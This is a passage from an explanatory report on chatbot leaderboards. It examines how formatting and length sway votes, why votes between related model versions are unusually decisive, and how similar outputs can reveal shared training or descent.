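| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
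| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |

(These percentages can't be compared directly with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers and LMSYS used the proportional one.)

Each of these advantages is small, but the formula multiplies them. An answer one standard deviation ahead in each of bold, headers, length and vocabulary variety would have odds of about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether pairs of formatting features, such as bold text under headers, had an extra effect together, and found no reliable evidence that they did.

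Most of the formatting estimates shrink considerably from left to right. Bold text, lists and headers tend to occur together and in long answers, so the fit divides one shared advantage among them, and the division depends on which other variables the fit includes. None of the columns gives the effect of adding only bold type to an answer. The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety were the most stable, with 95% intervals in the full fit of +8.8% to +13.6% for bold and +14.9% to +18.9% for vocabulary variety. Readability and average sentence length made little difference.

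The vocabulary result held up with other measures. It was +12.7% with a different standard index of variety, +11.7% without function words such as "le" and "de", and +13.3% without capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names. The result may still have little to do with elegant prose, since an answer full of specific technical terms also scores high on variety.

Length mattered much more when answers were short. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning in battles with shorter-than-median answers, compared with 6% in battles with longer ones. This looks more like a preference for complete answers than for long ones, since a very short answer probably leaves something out and another paragraph adds less to an answer that is already long.

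Part of the pattern also comes from differences between the models. Those with varied vocabulary tend to be ones that people prefer, perhaps for other reasons. Without a separate score for each model, the estimate for vocabulary variety would be +32.3% instead of +16.8%.

Zilinskas and colleagues also split the battles by subject and by task. The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects, from +15% in education to +64% in politics and government. By task, it was positive for explanations, summaries and advice, but −12% for translation, with an interval that included zero. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding requests (+13%) and losing on writing requests (−6%). Voters seem to favour formatting where it is useful, and a fixed taste for decoration wouldn't explain these differences. But the study sorted prompts into tasks using unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third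 of the prompts matched none of them.

These features help little in predicting individual votes. A fit using model scores and formatting matched 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and using the full set of features raised that to 64.2%.

### One turn or several

About 11% of the votes came after two or more turns of conversation, and in those votes formatting was less closely associated with winning. In the full fit, the estimate for bold fell from +15.8% in single-turn battles to +3.1% in longer ones, and the estimate for headers fell from +8.6% to +3.5%. Length fell from +10.9% to +7.7% and vocabulary variety from +16.2% to +13.7%, but neither change was statistically significant. When the fit included only formatting features, the estimate for bold fell from +30.1% to +7.4%.

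Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headings help voters find the main points of an answer, which matters most when they have little else to judge by. After a few turns, voters have also seen how well each model follows instructions and takes correction. This explanation is plausible, but voters choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may ask different questions or care about different things. The difference between early and later votes hardly changed when Zilinskas and colleagues allowed the effects of formatting to vary by subject, so subject matter, at least, is an unlikely explanation.

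The counting method may also explain some of the drop. Counts are totals for the whole conversation, so ten extra bold phrases could all be in one answer or spread over five, where they would be harder to notice. However, length is also totalled over the whole conversation, and its estimate fell much less.

### Which models moved

Correcting for formatting alone changed the scores little, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.985. But many models have nearly the same score, so a small correction can move a model many places in the ranking. Three models from the French developer Mistral were in the top ten before the correction, and all three fell: Mistral Medium 2508 from second to fifteenth, Mistral Large 2512 from third to twenty-fourth, and Mistral Small 2603 from ninth to thirty-third. GPT-5.3 rose from forty-fifth to twenty-seventh.

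When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved ten places or more. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34.

The platform's own leaderboard, which uses a different version of the data, showed an even larger jump. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first when style control was applied, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th. The corrected ranking fits the expectation, based on other evaluations, that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, but other results in the same list look wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12th and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was 27th, though the Pro model scores 155 and the Flash model 140 on the Capabilities Index, a broad benchmark-based measure from the research group Epoch AI.

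### Does the corrected ranking follow ability more closely?

If style control revealed the models' ability, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used Spearman correlations to compare three versions of the Compar:IA ranking (raw, corrected for formatting, and corrected for all features) with seven benchmarks. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The number after each benchmark in the table is how many of its models they could match exactly, and the last two columns give 95% intervals for the change from the raw ranking.

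| Benchmark (models) | Raw | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for all features | Change, formatting | Change, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (38) | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 | −0.199 to +0.005 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (32) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 | −0.223 to +0.011 |
| LiveBench, mixed tasks (17) | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 | −0.412 to +0.272 |
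| FrontierMath (13) | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 | −0.527 to +0.035 |
| SciCode, scientific coding (12) | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 | −0.364 to +0.022 |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles (10) | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 | −0.806 to +0.182 |
| Aider Polyglot, coding (10) | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 | −0.192 to +0.549 |

The formatting correction lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full correction lowered it with six. But every interval for the change includes zero, so either correction may have slightly improved agreement, slightly worsened it or left it the same. Seven drops are also weaker evidence here than they would be from independent benchmarks, because these benchmarks cover many of the same models and test related abilities. The intervals for the two broadest comparisons, which are the most informative, are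 consistent with at most a small improvement from the formatting correction.

The comparison with Epoch's index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest in the examples from the live leaderboard, so it can't show whether those two moves were improvements. And benchmarks lean towards mathematics, science and code, which make up a small part of what French visitors ask about. A ranking could therefore reflect the substance of everyday answers more accurately without agreeing any better with FrontierMath.

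Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with Arena's. The formatting correction raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval included zero. Arena's scores also come from votes, so closer agreement wouldn't show that either ranking measures ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on the correction.

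### A distraction or part of a good answer

These results may mean that presentation misleads voters. Someone comparing two long answers may glance at both and choose the one with headings and bold key phrases without checking what it says. Style control would then remove an error, and developers would gain nothing by adding formatting to win votes.

The other reading is that better models structure their answers more clearly because they better understand what matters. Putting three points in bold is useful only if the model has picked the most important three. When LMSYS introduced style control, it gave the similar example of working through a problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. On this view, the correction removes part of the quality it should preserve.

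Under both readings, well-formatted answers win more often, so counting more votes can't decide between them. Zilinskas and colleagues tried several checks that didn't settle the question either. Models that used more formatting had higher raw scores (a correlation of 0.60), but those scores come from the same votes that formatting may have swayed. The correlation between how much a model formats and how its score changes under the correction was −0.98, which confirms only that the correction lowers the scores of heavy formatters, as LMSYS designed it to do.

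Scale AI ran into the same problem when its fit also included the time an answer took to load, and people preferred the slower answers. Scale AI suggested that people unconsciously take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but warned that something outside the fit might explain the result. For example, slower models may have done more work and given better answers.

In one case from RSI Arena, length probably did add substance. Between the two rounds, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it further. The median answer from the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent's model grew from 61 tokens in the first round to 508 in the second, and the model's score rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. These scores already include the correction for length, so the longer answers were most likely also more complete, though the correction may have been too small for such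 a large change in length.

### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people the same content in different forms. In 2024 LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that platforms try such an experiment.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the API, and Scale AI showed it to voters unchanged. Both models tended to rank low, and correcting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. The missing formatting came partly from how the models were connected, so it is weaker evidence of poor ability than usual. This was close to a natural experiment, but nobody compared the same o3 answers with and without formatting.

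Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, though not on a voting platform. They took 100 short English questions from Arena and had GPT-4o produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For length, GPT-4o lengthened an answer and then shortened the result, each time with an instruction to change nothing else. Both versions in a pair were rewrites, which reduces the risk that people would simply prefer an untouched original. Three paid participants judged each pair, and the majority decided.

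People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more technical jargon 20.9%. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the margin of error is up to 10 points, so both results are clearly below 50%. The judges often disagreed about length, and the reported agreement rate implies that all three chose the same answer in only about one pair in six.

The result for lists and similar structure was the opposite. Reward models, programs trained to predict human preferences, chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

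So extra words that add nothing seem to count against an answer, although longer answers win most votes on the platforms. This suggests that voters there mostly reward the added content, and that correcting for length discounts some real quality. Structure can win votes even when the content stays nearly the same. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues told their participants to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice in writing, so these participants may have penalized padding that an ordinary visitor in a hurry would have let pass.

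AI judges can't replace people in such tests. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a single feature from each of 200 answers and asked several models to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured the versions with bold type, emojis or links. In Arena votes from the same period, Zhang and colleagues found that people also favoured bold type, but not emojis or links. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version 60% of the time, almost twice as often as people did.

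A randomized trial on Arena or Compar:IA would show how much formatting alone sways real voters. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that, if formatting works by directing attention, the effect would be larger in single-turn battles than in longer conversations. But a large effect wouldn't prove that voters were making a mistake, because a list can make the same facts easier to find and remember. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues on average helped people remember the material and apply it. To find out whether that also holds for chatbot answers, researchers would have to test what readers learned from each version as well as record which one they chose.

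## Votes between versions of the same model

Style control changes what a score measures, but each model still has only one score. The leaderboard therefore relies on the product rule, which uses A's results against B and B's results against C to predict how often A will beat C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails between related models. When voters picked a winner between two versions of one model, they chose the stronger version more often than the scores predicted. Laboratories often care most about this comparison, because it shows whether an update improved the model.

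### Why near-copies are a special case

The product rule follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If people choose tea over coffee two to one, they should still do so when the café adds juice.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example about music. Say that a listener is equally likely to choose a Debussy quartet or a Beethoven symphony, and a shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony under another conductor. If the listener also has no preference between the recordings, Luce's axiom gives each of the three options a third of the choices, so the quartet drops from a half to a third. In practice the new recording would mostly replace the other Beethoven, and the quartet would keep about half. (Later writers retold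 the story with a red bus and a blue bus.)

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom in this form. But near-copies can also lead to wrong predictions for pairs. If one Beethoven recording had slightly clearer sound, either recording would still win about half the time against the Debussy quartet, because that choice is mainly between composers. The product rule then predicts a nearly even contest between the two recordings. Yet most listeners would pick the clearer one, since they have little else to compare.

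### A multiplier for related models

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern by adding a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k_{AB}\,(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

The decisiveness of a pair, k, is how steeply the odds of winning rise with the score gap. Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets k = 1 for every pair. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. On Arena's scale, a 100-point gap would then have the same effect as a 137-point gap between unrelated models. If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning whatever the value of k.

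Bakshi and colleagues used one k for each kind of relation, because a separate k for every pair would let the formula fit almost anything. They fixed k at 1 for unrelated pairs. They labelled each pair's relation from public names and model documentation before using any votes. The main data were a public log of votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

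| Relation | Example | Related pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes within a generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Generations from one laboratory | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

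In the 2023–24 votes, the multiplier was higher for more closely related models. The intervals for those votes come from resampling whole model families, which guards against one unusual family producing the result. The version multiplier stayed between 1.34 and 1.43 when any single family was left out. But it is based on only 17 pairs from 12 families, and its interval is wide.

The 2025 column comes from a later Arena release with 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes. All three estimates are again above 1, but each interval includes 1 or comes very close to it. The estimates are stronger evidence together, because with a lower cut-off of 30 votes per pair, chance alone would produce a joint departure from Bradley–Terry this large less than 1% of the time. The results from the two releases are compatible, but the newer release is too small to show that the effect has stayed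 the same size.

### Llama 3 70B against Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between it and the smaller Llama 3. Their results against other models imply that it would win 60.3%.

The implied figure comes from subtracting log-odds. If the 70B model wins 45% of its votes against some third model and the 8B model wins 35% against the same model, their log-odds are −0.20 and −0.62. The difference of 0.42 corresponds to a 60.3% chance that the 70B model beats the 8B model. Bakshi and colleagues repeated this calculation for every opponent that two models shared and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

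The observed 64.7% corresponds to log-odds of 0.61, which is 1.45 times the implied 0.42. On Arena's scale, the two models performed as if they were 105 points apart, while their other results put them 73 apart. With this many votes, the margin of error on the observed share is about one percentage point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Applying the average multiplier for sizes, 1.26, would raise the prediction to about 63%, closing a little over half of the gap between the prediction and the observed share.

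The same comparison across all pairs gives a check that doesn't depend on fitting scores and multipliers together. For unrelated models, the observed log-odds averaged 0.99 times the implied ones, so the product rule held almost exactly. The ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other models from the same laboratory.

### Ties, timing and topics

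Voters were also less likely to choose a winner when the models were related. Ties, including "both are bad", made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Related models tend to have closer scores, which would produce more ties anyway, but most of the difference remained among pairs with similar score gaps. When voters did choose a winner between related models, they tended to agree on which it was.

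How an analysis treats those extra ties affects the answer, especially for versions:

| Change to the 2023–24 analysis | Versions | Sizes | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ties left out) | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| All ties kept as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Only plain ties kept as a third outcome | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Ties counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
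| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Debatable family labels left out | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

The version multiplier of 1.37 covers only votes in which the voter picked a winner. Counting a tie as half a point for each model, as Arena's method does, cuts the multiplier's excess over 1 by about half, because ties pull the average towards even and related models tie more often.

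Launch timing, another possible cause, doesn't seem to explain the multipliers. Arena shows new models often, so a new version may meet its predecessor mostly in its early weeks, when the voters and the other models on the site differ from later ones. But the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week. Votes between unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together doesn't make votes more decisive.

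Related pairs might also have been given different kinds of prompts from unrelated pairs. Reweighting the votes to give both groups the same mix of difficulty, coding, language and conversation length left the multipliers at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13. The size effect varied most across prompts, at 1.09 on the hardest and 1.51 on the easiest.

### Shared quirks

A 1927 idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone offers an explanation. Applied here, it treats an answer's appeal to a voter as the model's score plus noise, and the voter picks the answer with more appeal. The noise is everything that makes a particular answer more or less attractive than the model's average, such as a long preamble or a joke that this voter likes. Two versions of one model probably share many such quirks. If both open with the same preamble, an impatient voter marks both down equally, so the preamble doesn't affect the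 choice.

To turn this into a number, assume that the noise ε is normally distributed, with the same variance σ² for every model, and that its correlation between models A and B is ρ. The noise in the comparison is the difference between the two, and its variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

As ρ rises, more of the noise cancels, and a given score gap decides more of the votes. What counts is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Compared with unrelated models, whose noise has correlation ρ₀, the multiplier is therefore:

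$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, ρ₀ is 0 and 1 − ρ equals 1/k². For versions of the same model, k is 1.37, so 1/k² is 0.53 and ρ is 0.47. The same calculation gives a ρ of 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for other models from one laboratory.

These figures are approximate, because Thurstone's model assumes normal noise and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a slightly different distribution. They are also probably too low, because models from different laboratories are trained on much of the same text and so are likely to share some quirks. If ρ₀ were 0.3, the correlation for versions would be 0.63. In either case, the correlation describes how two models' appeal to voters varies together, not how similar the models are internally.

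Ratings from another project, PRISM, provide a more direct check. Its 1,396 participants each wrote prompts, saw up to four answers on one screen and rated every answer from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its ratings and measured how the remainders correlated between models. The correlation was 0.50 between versions of the same model, 0.27 between sizes, 0.33 between other models from one laboratory and 0.14 between unrelated models. By the formula above, 0.50 and 0.14 imply a multiplier of 1.31 for versions, which is close to the Arena estimate, but PRISM had only two version pairs.

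Economists have a general formula for such cases, called the moderate utility model. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) sets it out: the chance of choosing one option depends on the difference in value between the options divided by a distance between them. Decisiveness is one over that distance, so it is high for near-copies. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a related theory in which people learn about options from imperfect signals and choose less randomly when the options are easier to compare.

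In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) also multiplies the gap between two answers by a number for each pair, but the number represents how much attention the voter pays to the difference. If a difference is important but hard to notice, votes stay close to even. Near-copies should be hard to tell apart, so this theory would suggest a k below 1 for them, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite. Inattention may still explain some of the extra ties, since a voter who notices no difference can click "tie" instead of guessing.

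### Alike in wording more than in meaning

If shared quirks are the cause, votes should be more decisive between models whose answers are more alike, whatever their family. To measure likeness in wording, Bakshi and colleagues compared the words in two answers, giving rare words more weight. For formatting, they compared length and the numbers of headings, bullet points, bold phrases and similar features. For meaning, they used a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content.

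The main log has no answer texts, so this part is based on two smaller releases, the 2025 release and one from summer 2024. The table shows how much each measure improved the fit over plain Bradley–Terry, as a likelihood-ratio statistic. Under standard theory, a useless measure would score above 3.8 only one time in twenty. The equivalent threshold for the three family labels together is 7.8.

| Information added to the formula | 2024 (481 pairs) | 2025 (981 pairs) |
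|---|---|---|
| Family labels | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| Wording | 9.6 | 66.9 |
| Formatting | 14.1 | 38.1 |
| Meaning of the opening | 2.2 | 26.8 |
| Family labels, after wording | 7.9 | 0.8 |

In both releases, wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than meaning did. In the 2025 votes, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied k by 1.12. Versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair, so wording alone would multiply their k by about 1.3 to 1.4.

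Surface likeness may explain the whole family effect in the 2025 release but not in the 2024 release. Once the formula included wording, the family labels added almost nothing in 2025 but still added 7.9 in 2024, where formatting was a better predictor than wording. Bakshi and colleagues cut the 2025 data to the same number of votes as the 2024 data, and the labels still added little, so the smaller 2024 sample doesn't explain the difference. But 7.9 is barely above the threshold of 7.8, so the evidence for a separate family effect in 2024 is weak.

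These results also don't show that similar wording causes decisive votes. Shared training makes two models write alike, and it could also make them succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two models that are often compared on coding prompts will also format their answers similarly simply because the prompts are about coding. The classifiers that confused the sizes and versions of Llama picked up the same kind of surface similarity, but whether it can reveal a model's lineage is a separate question.

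### Correlations without family labels

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had already allowed for correlated appeal on Arena, without using information about families. Its data were 1.37 million comparisons among 129 models. Like Thurstone, the researchers gave each model an average score and some noise, and they estimated from the votes how the noise was correlated between models. A separate correlation for every pair would have required thousands of numbers, so they gave each model four extra numbers, one for noise of its own and three for how strongly its noise depends on three shared hidden factors. Two models that depend on these factors in the same way have correlated noise, which makes votes between them more decisive.

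That still adds 516 numbers to the 129 scores, and the benefit nearly disappeared on new data. With ties counted as half-wins, the typical error in the predicted number of wins per pair fell from 29.7 to 17.4 on the data Ameli and colleagues used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on the tenth of the data they held back. Another measure of error got slightly worse on the held-back data. This is typical of a formula that has partly fitted chance variation.

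Ameli and colleagues also sorted the top 100 models into clusters, which followed the ranking. The top cluster contained ChatGPT-4o Latest and Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental, which come from different companies but had the two highest scores. The other 98 models fell into groups of roughly neighbouring ranks. Ameli and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the score gap divided by the spread of the noise, so models with nearly equal scores are close whether or not they are related. The clusters are therefore performance tiers, as the paper describes them, and provide no evidence about whether models in the same family are alike.

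Bakshi and colleagues refitted this model and compared it with their own correction, which adds only a decisiveness and a tie rate for each of the three relations, six numbers in all. On held-out votes from the main log, their correction reduced the prediction error by about 0.1%. The more flexible models, including that of Ameli and colleagues, reduced it by about 0.02% at most and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the training data. Adding the family labels to the flexible model brought it level with the simple correction on randomly held-out votes, so the useful information came from the labels. Most of the gain came from predicting ties, and decisiveness contributed little.

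### What pairwise votes leave open

More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the full pattern of correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with three or more options and normally distributed noise, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same pairwise results. In the simplest case, all the models are equally strong, and each wins half its votes against every other whether their noise is unrelated or almost identical.

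Asking voters to pick the best of three answers would help reveal correlated noise. Suppose A, A′ and B are equally strong, but A and A′ are near-copies and B is unrelated. If the noise were independent, each would come first a third of the time. If A and A′ almost always rose and fell together, B would come first nearly half the time, like the Debussy quartet. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the whole pattern of correlations in their model. Their method also found sensible correlations in film ratings, such as 0.57 between the two volumes of *Kill Bill*.

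Votes alone cannot determine even a separate multiplier for each pair. Xing showed that, with a free multiplier for every pair, any scores that put the winner of each contest ahead can fit the votes perfectly. A lopsided result could come from a large score gap or a high k. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by using one k for all pairs with the same relation and treating unrelated pairs as the reference. Their method can estimate how decisive sibling votes are on average, but not how closely any two particular models resemble each other.

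### Little change to the ranking

Correcting the scores for family relations barely changed the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 data, the average model moved by 2.2 points, no model moved by more than 8, and no two siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the scores.

The predicted odds are less accurate between related models. On held-out votes, the log-odds predicted from plain scores were about 9% too close to even. Adding the decisiveness multipliers reduced the error to about 4%. The 9% error is much smaller than the 37% for versions of the same model, partly because most related pairs are different generations from one laboratory, where the effect is weakest. For a typical pair of siblings, a 10% error changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point.

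A developer can avoid the problem by comparing the two versions directly. In simulations using the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within about 3 points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were, because plain Bradley–Terry converted them into the wrong odds.

To test the correction on new models, Bakshi and colleagues estimated it on the 2023–24 log and applied it unchanged to related models in the 2025 release. They calculated the 2025 scores only from votes between unrelated models, so that sibling votes couldn't influence the predictions. The main outcome, the improvement in predicted win odds, was inconclusive. The estimated gain was about a hundredth of a percent of the overall prediction error, with an interval running from a clear loss to a larger gain. The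 2023–24 multipliers also tended to overcorrect. The best single multiplier for sibling votes in 2025 was 1.11, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.28, so the researchers couldn't establish from this test that the effect persisted across laboratories.

### Different voters, different prompts

Decisive votes between versions of the same model could also arise without any shared noise in a single person's judgment. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that users want different things, and found that when Arena votes are combined into a single Bradley–Terry ranking, a sizeable group of users can prefer a lower-ranked model to every model in the top places.

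A small example shows how differing tastes produce a high k. Suppose A and A′ are chatty models, with A slightly better, and B is terse and as good as A′. Half the voters like chattiness, which adds 2 to the log-odds of a chatty model against B, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 2. A's extra quality adds 0.5 to its log-odds against either model. Against B, A′ wins 88% of the votes from the first half and 12% from the second, or 50% overall. A wins 92% and 18%, or 55% overall. The product rule therefore predicts that A will beat A′ 55% of the time. A actually wins 62%, because both models are chatty and only the difference in quality affects the vote. Each voter follows the product rule exactly, so the error comes from pooling their votes.

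The two halves could equally be two kinds of prompt, with A and A′ both strong on one and weak on the other. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers stayed above 1 and even rose, but a topic such as coding still contains very different requests, so differences between prompts could still explain the result.

Bakshi and colleagues looked more closely in an experiment with four AI judges and 200 Arena prompts. Each judge chose the best of three answers, two from sibling models and one from an outsider. In a comparison set, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one sibling. If a model takes votes mostly from its sibling, the outsider's odds against that sibling should be higher when both siblings are present. When the researchers pooled the choices over all prompts, the odds were about 11% higher, as Debreu's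 example would suggest. When they compared choices only within the same prompt, the difference shrank to about 3% and the interval included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Part of the pooled result probably arose because siblings do well and badly on the same prompts. Arena's own votes can't be checked this way because almost every prompt is judged only once.

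## What similar answers say about shared origins and internal structure

Votes between sibling models are unusually decisive, and in the 2025 votes similar wording predicted decisiveness better than family labels did. Similar wording alone does not show that a developer built one model from the other, or that the two work the same way inside, because models can come to write alike in at least four ways.

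### Four ways to become alike

The most direct reason two models give similar answers is shared weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. A developer can train an open model further, and the new model often keeps the original's habits. Models that start from separate random weights can also become similar by learning from the same text or the same example conversations. A third reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers, without needing the other model's weights. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the two became hard to tell apart. Finally, developers who separately tune their models to please people may end up with the same lists, bold phrases and cheerful openings.

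These causes often overlap. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model, so each of these "R1 distillations" shares weights with one model and learned from the answers of another.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to separate the effect of weights from that of data. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 short factual prompts to continue and listed the 20 tokens each model ranked as most likely to come next. The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens on both divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens appear on many lists whatever the prompt, so they also subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts.

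| Relation between the models | Pairs | Overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| R1 distillation and the model it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one model line | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None on record | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares models from Pythia, a family of research models that were trained on the same text but share no weights. These models matched each other at least as well as the distilled models matched their own starting points, so shared training data alone can produce a strong resemblance.

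The resemblance also appeared before the models had learned many facts. After less than 1% of training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25, though the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so correct answers alone can't explain the resemblance.

Shared weights can still produce a much closer match than the table suggests, because the second row covers only models that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version had an uncorrected overlap of 0.81, while no Pythia pair exceeded 0.51. A score as high as 0.81 suggests shared weights, but one around 0.4 could come from several of the relations in the table.

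None of this isolates the fourth explanation, that models converge on what users reward. Isolating it would require comparing unrelated models before and after their developers tuned them on human preferences.

### From answers to a family tree

Biologists reconstruct the descent of species by comparing how often populations carry each variant of a gene. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied the same calculation to language models, with an unfinished text in place of a gene and its possible continuations in place of the variants. The method works as follows:

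1. Choose 128 contexts by cutting off lines from collections of mathematics or code somewhere between the 20th and the 100th character. A good context allows several continuations. "May the force be with" would be useless, because every model adds "you".
2. Have each model continue each context 32 times, and keep the first four characters of every continuation. (Models divide words into tokens differently, so comparing first tokens would create false differences.)
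3. For each context, calculate how often each model produced each continuation.
4. Calculate the similarity S of every pair of models from these frequencies, and turn it into a distance, −log S.
5. Build the tree by neighbour joining. This algorithm repeatedly joins two models or branches that are close to each other relative to their distance from all the rest, until everything is connected.

If P(a|g) is the share of a model's continuations of context g that were a, the similarity of models A and B is:

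$$S(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_A(a|g)\,P_B(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_A(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_B(a|g)^2\right)}}$$

In a single context with two continuations, if model A splits 75% to 25% between them and model B splits evenly, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.56, so S is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. Models with the same frequencies have a distance of 0.

Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their history. Using mathematics, the tree had exactly the documented branches. Using code, the branches were again right, but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were not clearly separated, probably because several of them were trained on versions of Common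 Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Short branches in that part of the tree therefore seem to reflect shared training data more than descent.

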